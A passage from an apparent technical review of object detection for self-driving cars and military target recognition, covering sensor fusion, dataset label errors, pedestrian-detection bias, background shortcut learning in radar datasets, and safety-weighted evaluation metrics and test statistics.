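| RF-DETR-X | Transformer | 58.6 | 40.3 | 76.2 | 3.2 ms |
| GTR-X | Scanning backbone, queries | 59.4 | 42.1 | 76.4 | 2.1 ms |

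The network's design affects accuracy much less than the size of the object does. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built a still larger version, the first real-time detector above 60 AP, which also scored much lower on small objects (43.2) than on large ones (76.2). Extra training data can help more than a new design. When Feng and colleagues pretrained their smallest network on an additional collection of photographs, its AP rose by 5.3 points on small objects and not at all on large ones.

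The old families of detectors are also merging. Ultralytics has announced YOLO27 but not released it. According to Sapkota and Karkee, its smaller models will be ordinary one-stage detectors, and its larger ones will use queries.

### From image boxes to three dimensions

A planner needs positions in metres, which a box in an image does not provide. A 1.2-metre child at 66 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 93 metres. A network can use other clues, such as where the feet meet the road, but if it was trained mostly on images of adults, it may place the child too far away.

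Modern cars therefore combine their cameras in a bird's-eye view, a flat grid of the ground around the car. In one approach, the network estimates a distance for each position in each camera's feature map and projects the features onto the grid. In the reverse approach, the software calculates where each grid cell appears in each camera's view and collects the features from there. BEVFormer uses this second approach, and Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe it in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* as merging several views over time. The detector then draws its boxes on the grid, where two people standing one behind the other are separate even though they overlap in the camera image.

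The bird's-eye view depends on knowing exactly where each camera points. If a knock turns a camera by 1 degree, an object 60 metres away moves sideways by about a metre on the grid. Upganlawar encountered an extreme case of this in a competition, where every class scored zero because the detector's boxes and the organisers' reference boxes were measured from different origins. The detector scored normally once both used the same origin.

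Lidar measures distance directly, so a detection network does not have to estimate depth. PointPillars, the network Upganlawar used, divides the ground into small squares and summarises the points above each square as a list of features. The resulting grid resembles an image taken from above, and the rest of the network processes it much as a camera detector processes a photograph.

Lidar's weakness is sparse data. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about 170 of them hit a pedestrian at 20 metres, but only about 7 at 100 metres. The beams also hit only the side of an object that faces the sensor, so the network has to infer the rest of a car's length. The same position error lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. A sideways shift of 25 centimetres brings the IoU of a pedestrian's 0.7-metre box below 0.5, but that of a 1.8-metre-wide car only to about 0.76.

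### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid reduces the risk from a closed class list. It divides the space around the car into small blocks, and the network estimates whether each block is occupied. Much of the training data can come from lidar, which detects surfaces without identifying them. A sofa on the motorway then appears as occupied space, so the planner can steer around it even though "sofa" is not on the class list.

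Smaller blocks require more memory and computation. A space 100 metres long, 100 wide and 8 high contains 640,000 blocks of half a metre, but 80 million blocks of 10 centimetres. A grid of large blocks can miss a cable or a thin pole. A filled block also doesn't show whether the object is a concrete barrier, a drifting plastic bag or a pedestrian about to walk into the road. An occupancy grid therefore works best alongside a detector with named classes.

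### Networks without an object list

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into a path or a steering command without requiring an intermediate list of objects. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trace the idea from early systems such as Nvidia's PilotNet to current networks that also process language. One advantage is that the network can use information that no object class describes, such as how a pedestrian glances at the traffic.

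A purely end-to-end network is much harder to inspect. After the Tempe crash, investigators could follow the software's changing classifications of the woman second by second because the software had recorded them. With a purely end-to-end network, they would have had only the sensor data and the chosen path. Nobody can tell from those alone whether a car that fails to slow down has missed the pedestrian or has predicted that she would wait.

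If a network plans a path without listing the objects it detects, engineers can add an output that draws boxes around objects using the same internal features. The part of the network that chooses the path may not depend on these boxes, so a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the car will respond. A stronger test is to remove the pedestrian from a recording and check whether the planned path changes.

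Vision-language models attack the closed class list from another side. They learn from pictures paired with text and convert both into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture of a boar and the words "wild boar" end up close together. A detector built this way computes a class score roughly as

p = σ(a · (f · t) + b),

where f is the embedding of a region of the image, t is the embedding of the text, a and b are learned numbers, and σ is the function that gave the confidence score above. A user can then add a class by typing its name. The version of YOLO26 that Jocher and colleagues built for this purpose reached 40.6 AP on a test with many more classes than COCO.

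The user of an open-vocabulary detector still has to think of typing "wild boar" or rely on the detector's built-in vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues also report that such models perform poorly on classes and kinds of image that were rare in their training data. Retraining a model for a particular task helps, but it loses some of its open vocabulary. GroundingDINO, the model they tested, was also slow, taking about 0.3 seconds per image. A car at 110 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time, so such models are more useful for interpreting an unfamiliar scene than for emergency braking.

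### Targets seen from the air

Aerial images make the small-object problem worse. Suppose a drone's camera records 3,840 pixels across a strip of ground one kilometre wide. A 7-metre tank is about 27 pixels long in that image. Resizing the image to 640 pixels across shrinks the tank to between 4 and 5 pixels.

The usual remedy is to cut the image into tiles and run the detector on each at full resolution. A frame 2,160 pixels high needs at least 24 tiles of 640 pixels, which means 24 times the work. The tiles must overlap, or a vehicle on the boundary between tiles would be cut in two. *GRAIN* (2026) describes how overlap creates duplicate boxes and fragments of vehicles. If the software keeps only a fixed number of boxes, those of common objects can crowd out those of rare ones, which in a targeting system may include the launcher that the operator is looking for.

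Vehicles also point in every direction when seen from above. A lorry 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked diagonally, fills only a third of an upright box. If a second lorry is parked parallel to it, with their centre lines 3.5 metres apart, the upright boxes have an IoU of about 0.35, and NMS with a limit of 0.3 deletes one of them. Boxes rotated to fit the lorries do not overlap, but the network must also predict their angle. In earlier YOLO versions, a tiny turn near 0 or 90 degrees could swap a box's width and height. Jocher and colleagues changed the definition of the angle, and accuracy on aerial images rose from 47.7 to 49.0 AP.

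Infrared images have no colour, so filters that learned to respond to colour are of little use. A tank that has just been driven is bright, but one that has stood all night can be as cold as the ground. Around dawn and dusk, objects and their background often reach the same temperature, so the contrast between them can almost vanish.

In SAR images, the network works from radar reflections, and its list of classes may be very short. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% accuracy at identifying details of targets after retraining a vision-language model on MSTAR, a collection of US military radar images from 1995 and 1996. The targets were of 11 types, including a bulldozer, a truck and a simple geometric test object.

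That figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a battlefield. Each image was centred on a target, so the model did not have to find one. For each type, the training and test images showed the same individual vehicle, seen from 17 and 15 degrees respectively. The images of three vehicle types came from a site in Alabama and those of the other eight targets from a site in Florida, so the background may have helped the model identify the target. Ramirez and colleagues warn that this could skew the results.

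A small drone has little computing power. The smallest YOLO26 network has 2.4 million weights, scores 40.9 in average precision and takes 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. The largest has 55.7 million weights, scores 57.5 and takes 526 milliseconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels about 1 metre while the smallest network processes an image and about 16 metres while the largest does, so a drone without a graphics chip may have to use the less accurate network.

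Engineers also compress networks by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 16 instead of 32. This is often harmless, but Robinson and colleagues saw the AP of one detector, D-FINE, fall from 55.1 to 0.5 after a simple conversion. Changing a setting in the conversion software fixed the problem. They also found that developers often publish the speed of the 16-bit network with the accuracy of the 32-bit one. An accuracy figure applies to a drone only if engineers measured it on the converted network the drone will run.

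## Collecting and labelling the training data

A detector learns only from its training images and the labels people give the objects in them. Rare objects appear in few of those images, and some objects that do appear are unlabelled. A network can also score well by learning something other than the object, as happened for years with military radar images.

### Rare objects

An extra hour of driving mostly records more cars, lane markings and adults on pavements. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on turning dashcam videos into driving simulations, explains that rare scenes therefore become increasingly expensive to collect. These scenes, which engineers call the long tail, include unusual objects, road layouts, behaviour and weather, often in combination. At roadworks, for example, cones and temporary signs may close a lane that the car's map shows as open, while a worker directs traffic by hand.

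If an object turns up once in 100,000 miles, collecting a thousand examples takes about 100 million miles of driving. Nobody can label that much video, so developers search it for hard cases. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Hand-written rules and a language model that also processes images picked out 6,888 miles, in categories such as construction, cyclists and debris. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in 3,100 of the original logs.

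The rules use labels produced by Waymo's software, such as detected objects and their predicted paths, so the search can miss objects that the software missed. Waymo also adds scenes that people pick by hand. A safety driver's sudden braking would be another useful signal because it does not depend on the software detecting anything.

A published score can also hide poor performance on rare classes. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) notes that the benchmark for nuScenes, a public driving dataset, merges adults, children and police officers into one "pedestrian" class, whose score depends almost entirely on adults. When the classes were separated, with no other change to the training method, AP for children was 0.1 out of 100. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reported AP for children between 3.9 and 6.0 for three existing detectors. Its own method, which runs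 a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and then merges their boxes, reached 32.1. This was still low compared with other classes, perhaps because a small child nearby looks much like a tall adult far away.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator can produce any number of pushchairs and roadworks, and nobody has to label them by hand because the program placed every object. But simulated images differ from real ones in noise, texture and reflections, and a network may learn features that exist only in the simulator. Upganlawar's lidar detector, trained in simulation, often mislabelled trucks at a real junction.

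*OpenLongTail* (2026) uses a generative model to synthesise rare driving scenes from the viewpoints of several cameras, and compares them with real recordings as training data for a driving model. It measures driving scores and collisions in a simulator. It does not test whether training on synthesised cyclists helps a detector find real ones. To test that, engineers would have to train one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then compare both on real recordings.

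### Missing and misplaced labels

Labelling is slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that drawing one box around a pedestrian took about 44 seconds of work. Their most careful procedure, which collected about 48 answers on what each box contained, took nearly four minutes of combined work per box. They used it to check the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a street dataset from 2012, and found that at least 18% were missing or badly placed.

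The same group then relabelled four widely used datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, give the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels:

| Dataset | Missing labels, all objects | Missing labels, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | Misplaced boxes, clear objects at least 40 pixels high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
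| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

The 57.4% figure for KITTI overstates the problem because it includes objects that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled in regions marked "don't care". Among larger, unambiguous objects, missing labels are far less common, and wrong class labels are rarer still.

The choice of labels has a large effect on the scores. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 AP against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones, which include many objects it had learned to ignore. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the same change and overtook YOLOv8-L. Penquitt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors mostly keep their rank when the labels change, which is true on COCO, where YOLOv8-L fell only from 51.7 to 47.8.

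Software can find some of these errors. The simplest method, listing confident detections that have no matching label, did better than three specialised ones in the 2026 tests. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its warnings were correct. On Cityscapes it found 44%, and 28% of its warnings were correct. Like Waymo's search, the method depends on a detector detecting the object first.

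*AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models to find 39 genuine errors in KITTI annotations. Some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. Training on such boxes teaches a network to report objects with almost no visible evidence.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Researchers knew before the current generation of detectors that children are harder to detect than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that all 24 of the top methods on a leading benchmark missed children more often than adults.

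In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the most detailed study since then, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on four sets of street images and labelled the people by age and gender. Skin-tone labels came from one existing American dataset. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and treated a person as missed if no predicted box had an IoU above 0.5.

| Group | People labelled | Missed, average of eight detectors | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
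|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% | 5.24% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% | 26.06% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.32% | 3.80% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.52% | 4.13% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.15% | 5.91% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.71% | 3.30% |

Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people than the average detector, but it still missed children five times as often as adults. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63%, though this is based on only about 70 children. Detectors also missed women slightly more often than men at night (36.6% against 33.2%), a statistically significant difference.

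In the final version of the study, the average gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians was 0.44 percentage points and not significant, by day or by night. This contradicts the widely repeated claim that the bias against darker-skinned pedestrians grew in poor light, which was reported in King's College London's August 2023 press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Because the study had 789 darker-skinned people from a single dataset, a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

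Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children's bounding boxes are smaller. A shortage of children in the training images could also contribute, and street photographs alone cannot easily separate the two causes. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) addressed this kind of problem by testing a transformer detector on real photographs and in a driving simulator, where they could change a pedestrian's skin tone or body size and control the fog. They found that the effects of skin tone and body size depended on who else was in the scene, and that distance and the severity of the weather also mattered.

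Newer detectors have not clearly fixed any of these problems. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). The detectors tended to miss people standing with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears from a car. Hidden legs affected detection more than hidden heads. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a hidden ankle or knee raised the miss rate by about 30 percentage points for ALFNet, but by less than 10 for Cascade R-CNN.

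Cascade R-CNN, an older two-stage design trained specifically on pedestrians, missed the fewest people and had the smallest differences between poses. The study did not record age or skin tone, so it cannot show whether the gap for children has narrowed. The results also do not carry over directly to commercial cars. A researcher quoted by King's College London was "quite sure" that manufacturers have the same problems because they build on the same open-source systems, but manufacturers also train on private data that outsiders cannot examine.

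### Learning the field instead of the tank

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that coincides with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. The clearest example in target recognition comes from MSTAR, the US radar collection on which Ramirez and colleagues tested their model. Modern networks score about 99% on its standard test of ten vehicle types.

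Each image also contains ground around the vehicle, which radar engineers call clutter. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes two earlier experiments on its effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, with no vehicle, and it named the vehicle type correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from whole images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the vehicle hidden. The blanked-out pixels may have caused part of that fall, because they were unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

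In radar images, the grass around a tank can reveal the tank's type. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground varied from type to type, and that the training and test images shared the same pattern. All the scenes were flat grassland, but differences in the height, density or wetness of the grass would be enough to change its radar echo.

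The researchers also measured how much the vehicle, clutter and radar shadow in each image contributed to the correct answer. They replaced these regions with noise in every combination. A region's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average rise in the score for the correct class when that region is restored, across all six orders in which the three regions can be restored. Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total in eight networks. The most accurate network, at 98.2%, relied on clutter the most. When the researchers evened out the brightness differences, clutter contributed less, but the larger networks still used its texture.

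*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which took nearly two years to build. The paper counts 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this includes each image in two coordinate systems, so the real number is about half. Shaya trained a recent network, ConvNeXt-Small, on both datasets under several conditions, applying the same masking in training and testing:

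| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background test used only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image. The ATRNet-STAR vehicles are not always centred, so another control gave the network only the position of the mask. The network scored 5.2%, which rules out position as the main clue.

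The background shortcut therefore exists in the newer dataset too. One likely reason is that its standard test splits the images at random, which can put nearly identical views of one vehicle in both the training and test sets. When the network was trained on scenes with sandstone and bare soil and tested on scenes with factories, streets and woodland, the background caused errors, and removing it raised accuracy by 8 points.

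A score of 99% on MSTAR thus showed that a network could sort that collection's images into ten groups, but not that it recognised the vehicles, because the test images contained the same background clues as the training images. The vehicle-only results show that the vehicles carry enough information for the task, but ordinary training does not make a network rely on the vehicles alone. The test is also easier because the vehicles are centred in the images. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) reports that moderate shifts and rotations of the target caused large drops in accuracy in early experiments on ATRNet-STAR.

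Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, changed the training to give less weight to background features, and accuracy on MSTAR improved. But this is weak evidence that the network ignores the background, because using the background also raises accuracy on MSTAR. Testing the network in new scenes would give stronger evidence.

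### Gaps in the target library

A radar image of a vehicle also changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down at the ground. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken at some depression angles and tested them on images taken at others, always with 230 images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though it might with a larger collection.

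Real target libraries usually have images of some vehicles from many angles and of others from only a few. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on images at the test angle for 30 vehicle types and withheld them for the other ten. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten types to one of the 30 familiar types. It had apparently learned to classify anything seen from that angle as one of the 30. With a 15-degree gap, accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

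A targeting system could therefore mistake a new enemy launcher for a familiar truck, or a civilian lorry for a launcher. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes comparing it with the closest angle in the library images of each candidate and sending the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

### Why military images are scarce, and what might help

A car company can collect more images by recording more streets, but an armed force may have only a handful of images of an enemy's newest vehicle, all from one satellite pass, and secrecy rules limit who may label them. Equipment also changes during a war. In Ukraine, crews have changed the outline of tanks by welding metal cages over them to stop drones. Vasankari (2026), a former naval officer, argues in the doctoral thesis *War Machine Learning* that data, rather than algorithms, is the main limit on military AI. In one of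 the thesis's studies, poor sonar images were enough to make the recognition networks fail.

Combat footage is the most direct remedy for gaps in military training data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about 2 million hours since 2022. Footage on that scale includes damaged vehicles, improvised armour and every season. But it still needs labels, and it over-represents the terrain, equipment and camera angles of one front. The number of hours also doesn't show how much the footage improves a detector's accuracy.

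Synthetic images, such as those made by calculating radar echoes from a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, could fill gaps in a library. Shaya considers this promising but warns that simulated and measured radar images still differ. The vehicle model must also be accurate, which is hard to ensure when nobody on one's own side has inspected the vehicle.

Pretraining reduces the need for labels. In one method, engineers hide parts of unlabelled images and train a network to fill them in, then retrain it on a smaller labelled set. SARATR-X learned this way from about 180,000 radar images. In Shaya's tests, it matched ConvNeXt-Small on whole MSTAR images and scored half a point higher on ATRNet-STAR. But it relied more on the background, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed, and reached only 16.8% in new scenes. Pretraining on ordinary photographs can also help. It raised one network's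 MSTAR score from 55% to 98% in tests by Li and colleagues, and made the network less dependent on clutter, though clutter remained its largest source of information.

Vasankari also proposes federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own secret images and share only what the network has learned. This could help allies benefit from each other's rare examples, but it would not supply images that none of them has.

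### Checks a reviewer can run

Background-only tests are easy to run. A reviewer covers every object with a blank square, retrains the network and compares its accuracy with random guessing. The square must be the same size for every class, or the network could identify the class from the size. Retraining with only the objects visible shows how much the network can learn without the background. If a road detector can't be retrained, a rougher test is to erase the pedestrians from a recording and count how many the detector still reports.

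The reviewer should also ask how the developers divided their data between training and testing. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set. All the images from a given place should go in one set or the other. In Shaya's scene-change experiment, the same network scored 96.8% on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from new scenes. Keeping later recordings for the test can reveal problems with new vehicles or camouflage.

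To audit the labels, reviewers should search a random sample of images for every object, without using the detector's output. If they find 1,000 objects and 60 have no label, the missing share is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.7% to 7.6%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because missing labels tend to cluster in crowded images. Reviewers should also count small, partly hidden and rare objects separately, since the overall figure can be acceptable even when a large share of the labels is missing for one class, such as children.

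## Measuring accuracy and deciding how much testing is enough

An evaluator can count a detector's errors by comparing its output with trustworthy labels for a set of test images. Judging safety from those counts is harder, because the standard scores give every object the same weight and the failures that matter most are so rare that an ordinary test set may contain none.

### Precision, recall and average precision

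Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. Suppose the test images show five pedestrians and the detector outputs six boxes, listed here from the highest confidence score to the lowest:

| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
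| 0.80 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.60 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.65, four boxes remain and three of them correctly mark pedestrians. Precision is therefore 0.75, and recall is 0.60 because there are five pedestrians in total. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 lets the detector find a fourth pedestrian but adds another false alarm. The detector misses the fifth at every threshold because it output no box for that person.

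Average precision (AP) combines all the thresholds into one number. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, define it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall in row n. Recall rises by 0.2 in each of the four rows with a correct box, so here AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes. A car runs at a single threshold, however, so two detectors with the same AP can miss different numbers of people on the road.

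The score also depends on how close a predicted box must be to the true one to count as correct. The nuScenes driving dataset uses the distance between their centres. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's tests, one camera detector had an AP for cars of 0.12 with a limit of half a metre and 0.80 with a limit of 4 metres.

### How the score can rise while safety falls

Suppose ten pedestrians are in view, nine on the pavement and one a child in the road. One detector finds the child and six of the others, a recall of 0.7. Another finds all nine people on the pavement but not the child, a recall of 0.9. If neither raises a false alarm, their average precision (AP) is also 0.7 and 0.9, respectively, so a developer who chose by AP would pick the detector that misses the child.

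A score that pools all classes gives every object equal weight, so a distant parked car counts as much as a child. Averaging class by class changes the weight of each class, but objects within a class still count equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

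Position errors have the same problem. A car brakes a little early if its detector places a lorry's box a metre too close, but may brake too late if the box is a metre too far away. The IoU is the same in both cases. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, changed the training loss of a driving network to give more weight to covering the near side of an object. The share of planned paths that hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although the network's standard detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5. These figures are averages over ten training runs, but the collisions were counted by laying planned paths over recorded traffic, without a car driving them.

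### Weighing errors by their consequences

Several groups have proposed scores that count dangerous errors more heavily. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight based on its distance, how close it will pass if nobody changes course, and how soon. Each factor falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity x approaches a chosen maximum Z, and the three combine into one weight:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t), where each factor is max(0, 1 − x²/Z²).

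This way of combining the factors has a weakness, because one high factor is enough to make the whole weight high. For example, suppose a parked car is 18 metres away and the test car will pass it in one second at a distance of 15 metres. With maxima of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, one of their settings, the parked car's factors are 0.19, 0.44 and 0.98. These give a weight of 0.99, almost the same as for a car on a collision course.

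Nine detectors were ranked by an ordinary score and a weighted score under 1,500 settings. The two rankings differed in 567 settings with a half-metre matching limit and in 1,425 with a 4-metre limit. Many of the detectors were nearly tied, so small changes in score could reorder them. In one example, the detector that led by 0.889 to 0.886 on the ordinary score trailed by 0.926 to 0.929 on the weighted score.

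Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If it closes on an object at speed Δv from a distance R, with a reaction delay t, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv · t)).

A vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with a 0.3-second delay before braking must decelerate at 4.2 m/s² to stop for a stationary car 10 metres ahead, but at only 0.7 m/s² for one 50 metres ahead. For a false alarm, multiplying the average deceleration by how long the false object lasts gives the speed lost unnecessarily. On the nuScenes dataset, one system produced 40,172 false cars and another 36,239, but the second caused about 50% more needless braking because its false cars lasted longer. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the ranking of the two systems was reversed.

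Between 65% and 93% of all the errors fell below the level that Kaul and colleagues considered critical. The rest were not necessarily near-crashes, because their filter ignores lanes and road boundaries. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the test car's path. They recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine more closely, not to certify a vehicle. *EPSM* (2025) also considers the severity of the crash that a miss could cause.

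A planner can also determine how much each detection error counts. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict where a car will drive over the next few seconds. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and scored the detector by how much the prediction changed. Missing a car in a nearby car park barely changes the prediction, so it has little effect on the score. When this score and the standard ones gave conflicting results for a scene, people agreed with this score 79% of the time.

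A score that people agree with may still not predict crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well scores predict crashes by running 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car. The correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for plain AP and 0.955 for AP weighted towards nearby objects. It was only 0.77 for a planner-based score simpler than the one Philion and colleagues used. Liao and colleagues report a weaker result for mAP, 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a score that checks whether each box covers the side of the object facing the car.

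One explanation may be the range in quality among the detectors in each comparison. Schreier's 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end, so some were probably much worse than others. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that mAP and the score by Philion and colleagues ranked all entries in a nuScenes competition almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. Average precision is good enough for rejecting a poor detector, but a developer choosing between two good ones should also look at weighted scores and individual misses.

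### When targets are rare

In a targeting system, precision depends on how common the targets are as well as on the detector. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A detector with 90% recall reports 45 of them. If it also misclassifies 2% of the other 9,950 vehicles as launchers, it produces 199 false reports. Only 45 of its 244 reports are then correct, a precision of about 18%.

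In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share b of vehicles that are targets,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The same detector can look excellent in a test and poor in the field:

| Setting | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 500 | 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| Search of the area | 50 | 9,950 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
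| Same area after most launchers have left | 5 | 9,995 | 4 or 5 | 200 | 2% |

As a campaign destroys launchers or drives them into hiding, precision falls even if the software is unchanged. For 90% of reports in the original search to be correct, the detector could mistake only five other vehicles for launchers, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

The ROC curve, a common chart, does not show this problem because it plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and neither depends on how rare the targets are. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the curve can mislead when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

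An analyst who checked the reports, kept all 45 correct ones and rejected 95% of the false ones would raise precision to about 82%. But the analyst needs information that the detector lacks. If both work from the same blurred picture of a lorry with a long tube on its back, they may make the same mistake.

### How many clean trials a rare failure requires

If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. Drug regulators apply this "rule of three" to side effects that no trial patient had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

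A car therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss to show that it meets the illustrative requirement worked out earlier, at most one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. If a pedestrian is in its path once in 100 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, or just over eight years for a thousand cars driving ten hours a day. *SceML* (2021) cites an estimate by Wachenfeld and Winner that it would take almost 8 billion kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car fails less often than a human driver.

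A detector that only just met the requirement would have a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, a detector would need to miss only one pedestrian in about 2.8 million. A single miss during the test raises the number of encounters required from 300,000 to about 474,000.

### What counts as one trial

Developers can film 300,000 frames in little more than eight hours at ten frames a second, but those frames are not 300,000 trials. Because errors in successive frames are linked, an approach lasting 50 frames is much closer to one trial than to 50. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

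n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 encounters of 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 50,000 frames are worth about 1,100 independent ones.

Whole encounters can be related too, for example when they all happen on the same wet evening. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how conditions can move a system into a region of inputs where it fails and keep it there for a while. They also found that a run without failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a run with a few. A run without failures might mean that the system is reliable, or that its successes come in long streaks and a streak of failures has not started yet. If a few failures are scattered through the run, such streaks are less likely.

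An assessor also needs to know which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to override a car's planned path. If the log records that this software failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach an overconfident conclusion.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

Retraining produces a different network with its own errors, so encounters that the old version handled correctly cannot simply be counted as evidence that the new one is reliable. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list software updates among the reasons the usual assumption of a constant failure rate may not hold.

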